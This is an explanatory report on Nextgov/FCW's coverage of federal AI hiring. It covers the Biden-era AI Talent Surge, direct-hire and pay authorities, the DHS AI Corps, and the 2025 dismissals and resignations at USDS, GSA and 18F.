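# Nextgov/FCW reporting on federal AI talent, hiring surges and the AI workforce

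## Nextgov/FCW and the rules for hiring federal technologists

Nextgov/FCW is an American trade publication that covers technology in the federal government. Its readers work in agency IT offices, at companies that sell to those offices, and in related policy jobs. Since 2023 it has covered the government's campaign to hire artificial intelligence specialists under President Biden, the 2025 workforce cuts that removed many of those recruits, and the new hiring drive that the Trump administration launched in December 2025. Much of this coverage concerns personnel rules, because they determine how fast an agency can hire an engineer and how easily it can dismiss one.

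### The publication and its evidence

GovExec, a media and data company, owns Nextgov/FCW. FCW began in 1987 as a print weekly on the business of federal IT, and Nextgov followed in 2008 with more focus on new technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *About* page. The two competed until September 2021, when GovExec bought the public-sector business of 1105 Media, including FCW, according to Washington Technology's *NextGov, FCW to combine editorial operations* (2023). For a while, Nextgov covered emerging technology and FCW covered procurement and policy. In May 2023, Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider announced in *Combining FCW and Nextgov* (2023) that the two would merge because the split suited neither readers nor customers.

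Natalie Alms, Edward Graham and Christian Robles have covered the federal AI workforce. Nextgov's *Contact Us* page listed Alms and Graham as staff in April 2026, but not Robles. Their stories also run on GovExec's other sites, including Government Executive and the military title Defense One. For example, Government Executive's *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent* (2025), about a December 2025 bill called the AI Talent Act that would set up tech hiring teams in agencies, ran on Nextgov.com under the same headline. Such a pair counts as only one confirmation.

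Some of the stories are easier to check than others. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (February 2024) draws on a memo from the government's human resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM); a report from Congress's auditors; and comments from OPM and a named professor. Most of that is on the public record. According to an editor's note, the publication later updated the story to add two tasks that OPM had finished.

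By contrast, Nextgov/FCW's *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards* (2026) takes its central fact from an OPM official who spoke anonymously. The anonymity matters little there because OPM's director, Scott Kupor, made much the same point in a signed blog post. It matters more in the coverage of the 2025 cuts, which draws on internal emails that reporters saw and on employees who would not give their names, as well as former officials who did. Alms's April 2026 story ends with a contact on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for sending tips.

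### How an ordinary hire works

Most federal civilian jobs belong to the competitive service, where applicants compete on merit under a system dating to the Pendleton Act of 1883. The service had about 1.2 million employees in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). Agencies do the hiring under standards that OPM writes.

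Before a job is advertised, the manager describes it, and a human resources specialist known as a classifier matches the description to one of 609 classification standards (the count in OPM's *Hiring is Hard*). The match determines the title, the pay level and the occupational series, a numbered job category such as 2210 for information technology or 1560 for data science. Most of these jobs are on the General Schedule, a pay scale that runs from GS-1 to GS-15 with ten steps in each grade. The agency also needs a job analysis, which lists the tasks and the skills they require. Since October 2025, a strategic hiring committee in each agency has had to approve every vacancy.

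The agency then posts the job announcement on USAJOBS, the government's job site. Regulations require the announcement to include 18 items, from the duty location to the basis for rating applicants. The Merit Hiring Plan, a memo that OPM and the White House issued in May 2025, added four essay questions for jobs at GS-5 and above. One asks how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders. In November 2025, three federal employee unions sued over the questions.

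When the announcement closes, the agency rejects applicants who are ineligible or lack the minimum qualifications, then rates and ranks the rest. For years many agencies did the rating with a questionnaire on which applicants scored their own skills, often from one to five, a method that favors confidence over competence. In the Chance to Compete Act of 2024, Congress told OPM to replace self-rating with real tests, and the Merit Hiring Plan ordered agencies to immediately stop using self-ratings to rank applicants. Agencies must now use at least one technical or alternative assessment in every competitive hire.

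Veterans' preference applies when agencies rank applicants. Under the usual method, category rating, the agency sorts qualified applicants into quality bands and places eligible veterans ahead of everyone else in their band. The manager chooses from the resulting list, called a certificate. According to training slides in USALearning's *Overview of Federal Hiring Process* (2021), human resources checks that the choice followed the category-rating and preference rules before anyone notifies the selected applicant.

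OPM's model allows 80 days for a whole hire. A Treasury Department chart of that model puts 29 of those days after selection: three for the tentative offer, ten for security and other pre-employment checks, two for the official offer and fourteen until the start date. Delays can extend this, and a job that needs a high-level security clearance can take months. The number of people selected can therefore be much higher than the number onboarded, meaning those who have started work.

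### What direct hire takes out

Direct-hire authority lets agencies skip part of this process. OPM can grant it for a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need, at an agency's request or on its own initiative. The rules below are based on OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* page.

| Stage | Ordinary competitive hire | With direct-hire authority |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Agency sets series, title and grade | Unchanged |
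| Public notice | Announcement on USAJOBS | Unchanged |
| Displaced federal staff | Priority for eligible people who lost federal jobs | Unchanged |
| Minimum qualifications | Agency checks every applicant | Unchanged |
| Rating and ranking | Agency compares applicants and ranks them | Removed |
| Veterans' preference | Eligible veterans move ahead | Removed |
| Background checks and start date | Required | Unchanged |
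| Probation | One year | One year, unless earlier federal service counts |

Direct hire shortens only the middle of the hiring process. It doesn't help a manager whose job description is still waiting to be classified, or whose chosen engineer takes another offer during the background check. Veterans also lose their usual preference under direct hire. OPM tells agencies to select them "as they are found," like any other qualified candidate.

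Agencies that used direct hire authority for AI jobs still liked it. In GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*, Michael Boyce, who directed the Department of Homeland Security's team of AI specialists, called the authority instrumental to finding and keeping them. His remaining complaint was about how the government advertises its jobs, a step that direct hire does not remove.

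Agencies can also save time by sharing certificates, which let one agency hire from another's list of people already found qualified. CDO Magazine reported that guidance from 2026 tells agencies to make at least 60% of competitive-service hires through shared certificates.

### The authorities for AI jobs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 started the AI Talent Surge, the hiring campaign for AI staff, and gave OPM a string of short deadlines. On December 29, 2023, OPM declared a critical hiring need and opened direct hire to all agencies for AI work at grades GS-9 to GS-15. The authority covers four kinds of job:

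- information technology specialists (series 2210)
- computer scientists in AI (1550)
- computer engineers in AI (0854)
- management and program analysts (0343), whose work must involve designing and developing systems that use machine learning

Data scientists are not on that list. Agencies can hire them directly under an older authority for science and engineering jobs, which OPM issued in 2018 and amended in September 2024, but only at GS-11 and above. Agencies therefore can't use either authority to hire a junior data scientist at GS-9, though they can directly hire a junior IT specialist to do AI work.

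Both authorities run to December 31, 2028, unless OPM ends them sooner. OPM justified the AI authority by citing the Biden order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but OPM's page still listed it in July 2026.

OPM also let agencies hire outside the competitive service through Schedule A appointments. Government Executive (2024) reported that these covered temporary jobs needed to carry out the order, such as assessing an agency's AI capacity or bringing in technical staff, and that this permission also lasts through 2028.

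OPM next addressed pay. On February 27, 2024, the last day of a 120-day deadline, its then director gathered the existing pay tools into one memo, Ahuja's *Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs* (2024). An agency could offer a recruit for a hard-to-fill job an incentive of up to 25% of basic pay for each year of a service agreement, for at most four years. On a $100,000 salary, the maximum is $100,000 over four years. The agency could also start a recruit as high as step 10 of the grade instead of step 1, and repay up to $10,000 a year in student loans, to a total of $60,000. It could add up to 25% of basic pay for staff likely to leave.

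Agencies could do all this on their own authority, but they needed OPM's approval for the larger exceptions: special pay rates for whole groups, incentives of up to 50%, and "critical position pay," which can reach the top rate of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for cabinet-level officials. Ahuja told agencies that if OPM had approved direct hire for a job, that alone was enough to document it as hard to fill. OPM has since changed the rules on recruitment and relocation incentives in a regulation that took effect on February 13, 2026.

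### The overdue job series and the "talent blip"

OPM moved much more slowly on an older instruction from Congress. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OPM to identify the skills that AI work requires, create an occupational series for AI or update an existing one, estimate how many AI employees each agency had, and forecast those numbers two and five years out. The 18-month deadline passed in July 2022. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that OPM had not met the requirements for the series, the estimate or the forecast. At a hearing on January 17, 2024, Representative Nancy Mace complained that OPM had neither identified the gaps in AI talent nor created the series, according to MeriTalk.

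Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who directs the university's RegLab, stated the objection most sharply in an email to Nextgov/FCW that February. Ho praised what OPM had done since the executive order, including direct hire, but called the delays "puzzling," faulted OPM's lack of transparency, and warned that without a forecast and an occupational series the "talent surge" could turn into a "talent blip." Stanford Law School reproduces the comment verbatim on its site.

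OPM told Nextgov/FCW that it had finished the estimates and forecasts, although GAO had written that OPM supplied no documents to show this. OPM also rejected the idea of a single AI series as "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions."

By May 2024 GAO accepted that OPM's estimate and forecast existed, so OPM had caught up on the numbers, at least formally. It is less clear how much a five-year forecast could be worth at that stage. According to OPM's *Artificial Intelligence* page, when OPM later reviewed 24 agencies, six included AI in their workforce planning, ten were working on it, and eight either did not include it or had not addressed the question.

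The series never came. On April 29, 2024, OPM issued guidance instead, in Hinton's *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (2024). Agencies keep the existing series and may add "(AI)" to a job title, as in "Data Scientist (AI)." Work counts as AI work if it passes four tests:

1. It fits OPM's definition, which centers on designing and developing systems that use machine learning and natural language processing.
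2. The employee does it regularly and continuously.
3. It is a substantial part of the job, at least 25% of the employee's time.
4. The agency would require higher-level AI knowledge and skills when hiring for the post.

OPM's case against a single AI job series is reasonable. The guidance gives examples that run from health scientists to an agricultural engineer who works with drones, and one series would fit them badly. But without one, nobody can count the government's AI staff by looking up a series number. The optional AI title is a weak substitute, since OPM reserves it for people who do AI work most of the time. Someone who spends a third of the week building models does AI work by OPM's tests but doesn't get the title. Because the title misses such people, Ho's worry about planning still applies, even with a forecast on file.

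GAO still listed its recommendation as open in June 2025. OPM has since said, in its *Appendix* on outstanding audit recommendations, that its corrective actions are complete. OPM has also rewritten the 2210 series, which many AI recruits share with network administrators and help-desk staff. Kupor (2026) named AI among the technologies changing IT work in *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard*. An OPM official told Nextgov/FCW that the new standards for technology staff drop degree requirements. OPM wants to cut the number of classifications by at least a quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Elevates Tech Over Reading Skills For New Hires*, so a separate AI series now looks unlikely.

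### Technology teams, probation and fixed terms

Some technologists come to agencies through central teams. The Obama administration set up the U.S. Digital Service (USDS) in the White House in 2014 to build and repair agencies' digital services. The Trump administration renamed it the U.S. DOGE Service in January 2025. 18F, also founded in 2014, was a software consultancy within the General Services Administration (GSA), and other agencies paid for its work.

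GSA also ran two fellowships that the surge used for AI hiring. The Presidential Innovation Fellows placed experienced technologists in agencies as senior advisers for a year. The U.S. Digital Corps took people early in their careers for two years, with a permanent federal job at the end, according to the surge task force's report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*.

Fellows like these usually hold term appointments, federal jobs with a fixed end date, so an agency can shrink such a team by not renewing them. A probationary employee may hold a permanent job but is still in the first year or two of it, when the agency can dismiss them far more easily. People hired through direct hire also serve this probationary period, so a specialist with no earlier federal service who took a permanent post under the AI authority in the summer of 2024 was still on probation in February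 2025, when the mass dismissals of probationary staff began.

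## The AI Talent Surge and the Homeland Security AI Corps

Executive Order 14110 contained over 100 requirements for federal agencies, by GAO's count, and one part covered recruiting people to carry them out. It gave the White House's science and budget offices 45 days to identify which kinds of AI talent the government needed most. USDS and the GSA fellowships had to start recruiting within the same period. OPM had to set up a working group on technical recruiting across the government and review the hiring and pay rules. That review led to the direct-hire authority of December 2023 and the pay memo of February 2024. Agencies also had to train their existing staff, and by November 2024 OPM had run 14 introductory AI sessions for nearly 18,000 employees (OPM, 2024).

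The order created the AI and Tech Talent Task Force to speed up and track the hiring. The White House deputy chief of staff for policy convened it with the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its other members came from OPM, the GSA division that ran the fellowships, the White House office that recruits political appointees, and the councils of agencies' personnel, data and AI chiefs. In April 2024 the task force sent the president its progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*. Most of the numbers that Nextgov/FCW and other outlets published about the surge that spring come from that report.

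In September 2024, GAO found that agencies had fully met all 13 of the management and talent requirements it checked, which were due by the end of March 2024. The requirements included convening the task force and setting up a White House AI Council. Agencies could complete these steps without hiring any specialists, so the hiring itself has to be judged from the task force's numbers.

### How recruits came in

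Most recruits applied for ordinary agency vacancies. By the end of March 2024, more than 15 agencies had brought on at least one person this way, and about 30% of the job announcements used direct hire, according to *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*. The task force listed data scientists and operations researchers among the jobs that OPM had opened to direct hire for AI, but that authority covers four kinds of job and includes neither of these.

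In January 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced a large, separate joint recruitment of data scientists, led by the task force. In this kind of pooled hiring, several agencies recruit together and choose from the same set of qualified applicants. The official tallies don't show how many data scientists were hired through the pool.

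A third route was through fellowships: the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the U.S. Digital Corps planned to take on a combined 114 technologists in 2024. Within two weeks of Biden signing the order, more than 2,500 people had applied to them for AI or AI-enabling jobs.

A coalition led by the nonpartisan Tech Talent Project also sponsored job fairs called Tech to Gov. In Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*, Jennifer Anastasoff, who co-founded the Tech Talent Project after helping to found USDS, said that plenty of technologists want government jobs but "don't know how to navigate government hiring." At the fairs they could apply directly, and some recruiters made tentative offers on the spot. The task force credited the fall 2023 fair, where 32 federal agencies advertised about 100 roles, with over a hundred hires. That fair covered technology jobs in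 general, so its hires can't simply be added to the surge's total.

The April 18, 2024 fair was specifically for AI talent. The task force reported that over 800 technologists attended, while OPM later reported more than 1,700 registered attendees. Both counted about 1,700 one-on-one conversations, so many people probably registered but didn't attend. Demand had not fallen by October 2024, when OPM recorded over 2,000 registrations for the next fair and a waitlist of about 3,400.

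### The April 2024 targets

Nextgov/FCW covered the task force's report within days in *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going so far*. It reported that agencies had hired over 150 people into AI and AI-enabling roles and intended to hire over 500 more "in fiscal 2025," and that the technology programs expected to bring in 94. The task force's table breaks the numbers down by hiring route. The table's first period begins on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed the order.

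| Route | Hired by March 31, 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 | Planned, September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' own hiring | 150+ | No figure | 500+ |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 | To be determined |
| U.S. Digital Corps | 0 | 52 | To be determined |
| USDS | 1 | 7 | To be determined |
| Total | 172+ | 72+ | 500+ |

The familiar figure of 150 covers only the agencies' own hiring. Adding the 22 people whom the technology programs had already hired brings the total to at least 172. Those 22 also count toward the 94, and the other 72 were still to come. Nextgov/FCW correctly gave 94 as the total "between last fall and the end of the summer." Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* reported that 94 were "expected to join," which makes it sound as if all of them had yet to join.

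The 500 hires were planned by the end of fiscal 2025, not strictly within it. The task force wrote "through FY25," and the table's last column starts a month before fiscal 2025 does. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September. Nextgov/FCW was therefore off by at least a month, and possibly more, because the table has no agency figure for April to August 2024 and the 500 could include hires in those months too. Federal News Network's version, "between now and the end of fiscal 2025," follows the text most closely. CIO Dive wrote "through the end of 2025," which adds three months if readers take it to mean the calendar year.

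Even 500 would have left agencies short, since they told the task force they required over 350 more professionals to meet current needs. Nextgov/FCW reasonably took this to mean over 350 on top of the 500. The agencies supplied all these numbers, and the task force doesn't describe any check on them.

The 500 figure also excludes the Defense Department, whose targets were much larger. Nextgov/FCW reported them as more than 2,500 "AI professionals" in the current year and upwards of 9,000 the next. The report's wording is "by FY24" and "by FY25," so the 9,000 could include the first 2,500. Both targets covered AI and AI-enabling staff, a much wider group than "AI professionals."

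### Who counted as AI-enabling

The task force took its definition of AI and AI-enabling roles from OMB's March 2024 policy on agencies' use of AI. The definition covers roles whose holders make contributions "important for successful and responsible AI outcomes." The examples include data scientists, statisticians, computer scientists, software engineers and product managers. They also include economists and sociologists who study the effects of AI, lawyers and civil rights staff who guard against its misuse, managers who run AI rollouts, and the technical recruiters who hire them all.

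There is a good case for counting non-technical hires. An agency that buys a system for screening benefit claims needs a lawyer who understands algorithmic bias about as much as it needs an engineer. But this definition is much looser than OPM's test for AI work, published three days after the date of the report, which centers on designing and developing AI systems. A recruiter who never works on a model counts toward the surge but fails OPM's test. Nextgov/FCW listed civil rights professionals among the people agencies wanted, but the line under its headline referred to "500 feds with AI expertise," a claim the task force's number doesn't support.

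The task force published a split between AI and AI-enabling staff for the two GSA fellowships, but not for agency hires. Of the 114 technologists the fellowships planned to hire in 2024, 35 were AI-specific, 51 were AI-enabling, and 28 were neither. If agencies hired in similar proportions, well under half of the 150 were AI specialists in the narrow sense. There is no way to check this, and agencies filling vacancies may have hired quite differently from a fellowship.

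### Three figures for the rise in applications

Press accounts of the report variously described applications as doubling, growing by 288%, or growing by over 2,000%. All three figures come from the task force, but they measure different things.

The doubling compares applications for AI and AI-enabling roles in January to March 2024 with similar periods in 2022 and 2023. The 288% is the average increase for the technology programs, to nearly four times as many applications as before, in the month after the order, when publicity was at its height. The largest figure, 2,325%, is the increase in AI applicants to USDS alone. Nextgov/FCW reported it as an increase of over 2,000% in USDS "applicants," without specifying that it covered only AI applicants.

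The 2,325% increase probably started from a small number. USDS drew 3,109 new applicants during the surge, 507 of whom had AI or AI-enabling expertise. If the percentage refers to those 507, the earlier comparison group was about 21 people.

The figure for agencies' own hiring is less clear. The table lists a change of about 200%, which strictly means a tripling, while the text refers to a doubling of applications. Possibly someone wrote 200% to mean "twice as many." The doubling is the most useful of the three figures because it covers a full quarter and compares it with the same season in earlier years. But a lack of applications was never what limited hiring. USDS had 507 AI applicants and planned to have hired eight AI staff by the end of August.

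### The count after April

On July 26, 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported over 200 hires through the surge, including the fellows' first AI cohort and the first members of the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). By October 30, the order's first anniversary, the count was over 250 "AI practitioners," according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). OPM repeated that number on November 12 and described the hires as onboarded. This appears to be the last official figure, and LawAI's *US Tech Force* still used it when comparing the surge with the Trump administration's program.

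Hiring had slowed by then. The government hired at least 172 people in the first five months, about 34 a month, and roughly 80 in the next seven, about 11 a month. The technology programs had planned 72 hires for the summer, and the AI Corps hired about 30 people by October, which together would exceed the increase of 80. Other agencies may have hired very few people after March, or the programs may have fallen short of their plans. The White House may also have switched to a stricter count, since "AI practitioners" sounds narrower than "AI and AI-enabling."

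That total can't include the Defense Department if the department came close to its fiscal 2024 target of 2,500. OPM's November fact sheet has no separate figure for the department.

Opinions of the surge were mostly favorable at the time. Denise Zheng, chief AI officer at the contractor Accenture Federal Services, told Government Executive that the July figure was "quite impressive" given competition from technology companies and universities. In the same story, Pat Tamburrino, a former Defense Department personnel chief, said the new hiring tools mattered more than the number of hires. Anastasoff warned in the story that repealing the order's hiring section would do damage, because it helps to have a president say the work is important.

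The task force had asked Congress for more durable support, including $20 million for AI and technology staff at USDS, $8 million for digital teams at eleven agencies and $2 million for the two GSA fellowships. It also wanted to make the Digital Corps permanent. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, agencies had about eight months left to reach the target of 500.

### The AI Corps at Homeland Security

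The task force called the DHS AI Corps one of the most successful uses of direct hire, and reporters followed it more closely than any other part of the surge. DHS announced the corps in February 2024. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS launches hiring push for new AI Corps*, the department wanted to hire 50 experts that year for a team in its chief information officer's office. It modeled the team on USDS, so members would move between projects across the department, such as intercepting fentanyl and assessing disaster damage.

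The terms were generous by federal standards. DHS offered remote work at GS-15, the top grade, and did not require government experience or a federal-style resume, which is typically much longer than a private-sector one. Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, and Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer and chief AI officer, launched the hiring drive in Mountain View, California, in Silicon Valley.

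By April, Mayorkas was citing over 3,000 applications for the 50 posts, according to Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members*. FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*, published in March 2026, reports an eventual total of more than 14,000, or about 280 for each post.

DHS announced its first ten recruits in late June 2024, more than four months after the launch. Mayorkas told Axios that the new hiring rules had sped up the process. They may have, but it still took longer than the 80 days OPM's model allows for an ordinary hire. The comparison is rough because DHS was building a team from nothing and had thousands of applications to read.

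Nextgov/FCW's *DHS hires initial cohort of 10 to join its AI Corps* named Google, McKinsey and PricewaterhouseCoopers among the recruits' former employers, along with the Defense Department and the Naval Observatory. The full list in Axios suggests that DHS drew more on people with government experience than on Silicon Valley. Six of the ten had worked for the federal government, two of them in its digital service teams, and a seventh came from the contractor CACI. The other three, whose short biographies mentioned no government connection, were a product manager from PricewaterhouseCoopers, a founder of healthcare startups, and a former head of a trust and safety team at YouTube.

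The team kept growing through the autumn. FedScoop reported 31 hires, citing a DHS fact sheet, and at the end of October the White House said "over 30" people had joined. HSToday reported that 39 of the 50 had joined by mid-December and the rest were due to start soon. That left DHS 11 people short of its 2024 target. FedScoop later described the team as "comprising 50 positions" at its height, but this does not show whether 50 people ever worked there at once.

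### What the team built

The team's best-known product was DHSChat, an internal chatbot that staff could use with non-public information. The team's director, Boyce, who had come from OMB, announced it in December 2024 in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024). It was for the roughly 19,000 employees at DHS headquarters and pilot users in ten of the department's operating agencies. Nextgov/FCW later gave 19,000 as the number of the department's personnel, but that figure covers only headquarters staff. HSToday counted DHSChat among 20 AI projects that the team led.

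Abigail Haddad, a machine learning engineer on the team, described its work in early 2026 in FedScoop's *How to make Tech Force work*. The team built DHSChat in less than six months, and at one point almost a third of its members worked on it. Haddad attributes this to DHSChat being a new product with no existing team or contractor to displace.

On another project, the team's leaders spent nearly nine months trying to set up computing infrastructure at headquarters for training models, and it still wasn't working when Haddad left. Haddad later heard that the office had canceled the project because it couldn't afford a contractor to serve as information security officer, a role the team hadn't known it needed until many months in. This is one former employee's recollection, partly secondhand, but it describes a problem that faster hiring doesn't solve. An engineer brought in at GS-15 through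 direct hire may still lack the computing infrastructure to train a model.

### The team's fate

The officials who had set up the AI Corps began to leave as the administration changed. Hysen departed in January 2025. David Larrimore, the chief technology officer, had helped create the team and then took over as chief AI officer. He left on April 25, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure* (2025). Boyce directed the team, though that role is sometimes attributed to Larrimore.

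The same story said DHS was "reportedly looking to cut the AI Corps," crediting Federal News Network. A George Mason University list of news stories dates that outlet's article to April 3, 2025, and gives its headline as "DHS plans to slash HQ workforce, including AI experts," which is evidence of a plan.

The best evidence that DHS carried out the plan comes from Haddad, who lists the AI Corps among the technology teams that the administration dismantled. But the same article also refers to the dismantling of "parts of the AI Corps," which suggests that some of it survived for a while. In March 2026 FedScoop wrote that "reports suggest the team has since disbanded" and that the remaining members had been reassigned. FedScoop did not identify those reports, and DHS did not answer its questions about the team. A month later Nextgov/FCW's *Secret Service is embedding AI experts across the agency*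 (2026) referred to the AI Corps in the past tense without explaining what had happened to it.

The AI Corps has very probably ceased to exist as a team, but there is no official confirmation, and these accounts don't give a date. Claims that DHS disbanded it in 2026 may be based on the year of the reports rather than the year of the event, since Haddad attributes leaving government to what happened to the civil service in 2025.

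The Secret Service, a DHS agency, has since begun recruiting for a similar but smaller program. Chris Kraft, who helped establish the AI Corps as a DHS technology official, became the agency's chief information officer in December 2025. Two months later he advertised on LinkedIn for a new AI program, starting with ten people. He told FedScoop that it would be "similar to what we had with that DHS headquarters team," and told Nextgov/FCW that there is value in having the experts as federal employees "instead of just contracting for that capability."

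The AI Corps worked from headquarters and came into each agency as an outside group. Kraft's one change is that the new team will sit within the Secret Service, closer to its investigators and protective agents. That may spare it some of the friction Haddad describes between visiting technologists and the staff and contractors already on a project.

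## How the 2025 cuts reached the government's AI staff

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The revocation ended the AI Talent Surge's hiring campaign, but it did not by itself remove anyone already hired, because their federal appointments didn't depend on the order.

Other decisions that month threatened existing staff. Trump froze most hiring and turned USDS into the home of DOGE. OPM told agencies to list their probationary employees, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to cut at least 100 employees, feds inside the agency say* (2025). On January 28, OPM offered federal workers several months' pay to resign.

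### Why recent recruits were exposed

When the mass dismissals began in February 2025, no surge recruit had been in the job for more than about 15 months. Most people who had joined in the previous 12 months were still on probation. According to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), about a quarter of the federal job listings for AI roles dated from 2024 or later, so many of those hires were still easy to dismiss. Most people hired through the older listings had probably finished probation.

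Staff on fixed terms also had little job security. USDS employees served terms of two to four years outside the competitive service, with fewer protections than most civil servants, according to an expert from the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service in Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Service employees are being re-interviewed under DOGE transition* (2025). The 21 Presidential Innovation Fellows hired by March 2024 had only one-year terms, according to GSA's *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI*, so they were nearly due to leave when the cuts came.

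Many recruits also worked in central teams such as USDS, the GSA fellowships and the DHS AI Corps. These teams had made it easier to recruit technologists, but a new administration could close or reorganize one with a single decision.

### The routes out

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counted nearly 378,000 departures from 22 large agencies in 2025. Four routes matter most for the technology teams.

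| Route | What happens | Departures from the 22 agencies | Examples among technology teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal on probation | The agency ends the job, and the employee has few protections | 6,697 | GSA's technology programs |
| Ordinary resignation or retirement | The employee decides to go | 172,527 | 21 people at USDS |
| Deferred resignation | The employee goes on paid leave, then departs | 128,589 | USDS, number unknown |
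| Reduction in force | The agency abolishes the position | 6,331 | 18F |

USDS is part of the Executive Office of the President, which is not one of the 22 agencies, so these numbers don't include its losses.

Dismissals of probationary staff and reductions in force dominated the news but together made up under 4% of departures, while deferred resignation accounted for about a third. Some of these resignations were voluntary only in a loose sense. In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA continues slow drip of RIFs, nearly wiping out entire offices* (2025), a GSA employee described colleagues debating whether to hope for a layoff notice or stay and deal with the aftermath.

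Being on probation seems to have affected employees' chances of leaving less across the government than early coverage suggested. At 11 agencies with health or safety missions, 19% of probationary employees left in 2025, compared with 15% of all staff, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026). Over two-thirds of the probationary employees who left did so voluntarily. The gap was much wider at the Energy Department, where 34% of probationary employees left, compared with 19% of all staff. GAO's sample did not include GSA or USDS.

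Two federal judges ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate probationary staff, but higher courts put those orders on hold. In September 2025 a California court ruled that OPM lacked the authority to direct other agencies to dismiss probationary employees. The government's appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to GAO.

### USDS becomes the home of DOGE

Some USDS veterans at first welcomed the change. Trump's order kept the existing team and added a temporary organization, due to end on July 4, 2026, to carry out DOGE's agenda. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped create USDS, told Nextgov/FCW that the administration was "smart" to put DOGE there. Mikey Dickerson, the first USDS administrator, was surprised by how closely the order matched his old "wish list" for the unit. Scripps News' *Inside DOGE's 'hostile takeover' of the US Digital Service* also found cautious optimism among some staff.

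Then DOGE began re-interviewing the existing employees. Nextgov/FCW, citing two former team members and internal Slack messages, reported that DOGE asked staff about their current work, whether they would move to Washington, and why the organization wasn't delivering. Some had to complete technical assessments. Employees told Scripps News that the interviewers would not give their last names and asked which colleagues might not be worth keeping.

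The dismissals followed on Friday, February 14. One employee received an unsigned email saying that "USDS no longer has a need for your services," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed*. One dismissed employee publicly estimated that about 50 people lost their jobs, while another knew of 29. Nextgov/FCW later put the number at about 30 to 50.

It was also unclear who was running USDS at the time. The acting administrator left on February 6, according to Scripps News. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) quotes a sworn statement that the next one, Amy Gleason, was appointed on February 18. The dismissals came between those dates, and the White House did not immediately answer Nextgov/FCW's questions about who was in charge.

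Another 21 employees resigned together on February 25, writing in a public letter, "We will not lend our expertise to carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions." Nextgov/FCW covered the letter the same day in *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE*. The employees accused DOGE of firing technical experts, mishandling sensitive data and breaking critical systems. They also wrote that some interviewers had asked about political loyalty and shown little technical ability.

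White House spokesman Harrison Fields replied that "leftover career bureaucrats" who did not align with the president or DOGE were not welcome in the effort. Katie Miller, whom Trump had named to DOGE, dismissed them on X as remote workers who hung "Trans flags from their workplaces." Neither reply addressed the allegations about data and systems.

### Counting who was left at USDS

The published headcounts come from different people and probably count different things.

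| Date | Headcount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 200-plus | Nextgov/FCW |
| January 20, 2025 | Upwards of 160 | Staff who spoke to Scripps News |
| March 14, 2025 | 79 | Scripps News |
| July 2025 | About 25 | One person's estimate to Nextgov/FCW |
| January 2026 | About 70 | LinkedIn post cited by Nextgov/FCW |

The February dismissals and the joint resignation account for between 51 and 71 of the roughly 80 people lost in the drop from 160 to 79. Deferred resignations and individual departures could easily account for the rest. Nobody has explained the earlier gap between 200 and 160. Some staff may have left before the inauguration, or the larger number may include people whom Scripps News's sources left out.

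GAO's later findings make the July estimate of 25 in Nextgov/FCW's *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring* (2025) plausible, though it seems weakly supported on its own. GAO identified 127 USDS employees who had the title of digital services expert or consultant at some point after Trump took office. Only 20 of them still held their positions on January 16, 2026. If the team had about 70 people by then, its headcount had partly recovered, but roughly 50 of those people were probably newcomers.

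In Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026), a former USDS engineer also said that the US DOGE Service might still be working on old USDS projects, "but this is a different organization."

DOGE's temporary organization ended on schedule on July 4, 2026. Trump's order set no end date for the rest of USDS, so the permanent team could continue. Some DOGE staff stayed in other agencies. A Transportation Department employee told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that an "exceptional number" remained and were working more quietly.

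### GSA's fellows and 18F

GSA's technology group lost people in several rounds. In February 2025 supervisors began phoning staff to warn them of dismissal, and employees estimated that at least 100 would lose their jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW. A "significant number" were in the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the U.S. Digital Corps. Employees could see no pattern in the choices, and supervisors had no say in them. Some people on the list were existing government employees who had recently moved between agencies or between jobs within GSA. A GSA spokesperson said the agency was following OPM's instructions on probationary employees and was committed to a "respectful and dignified process."

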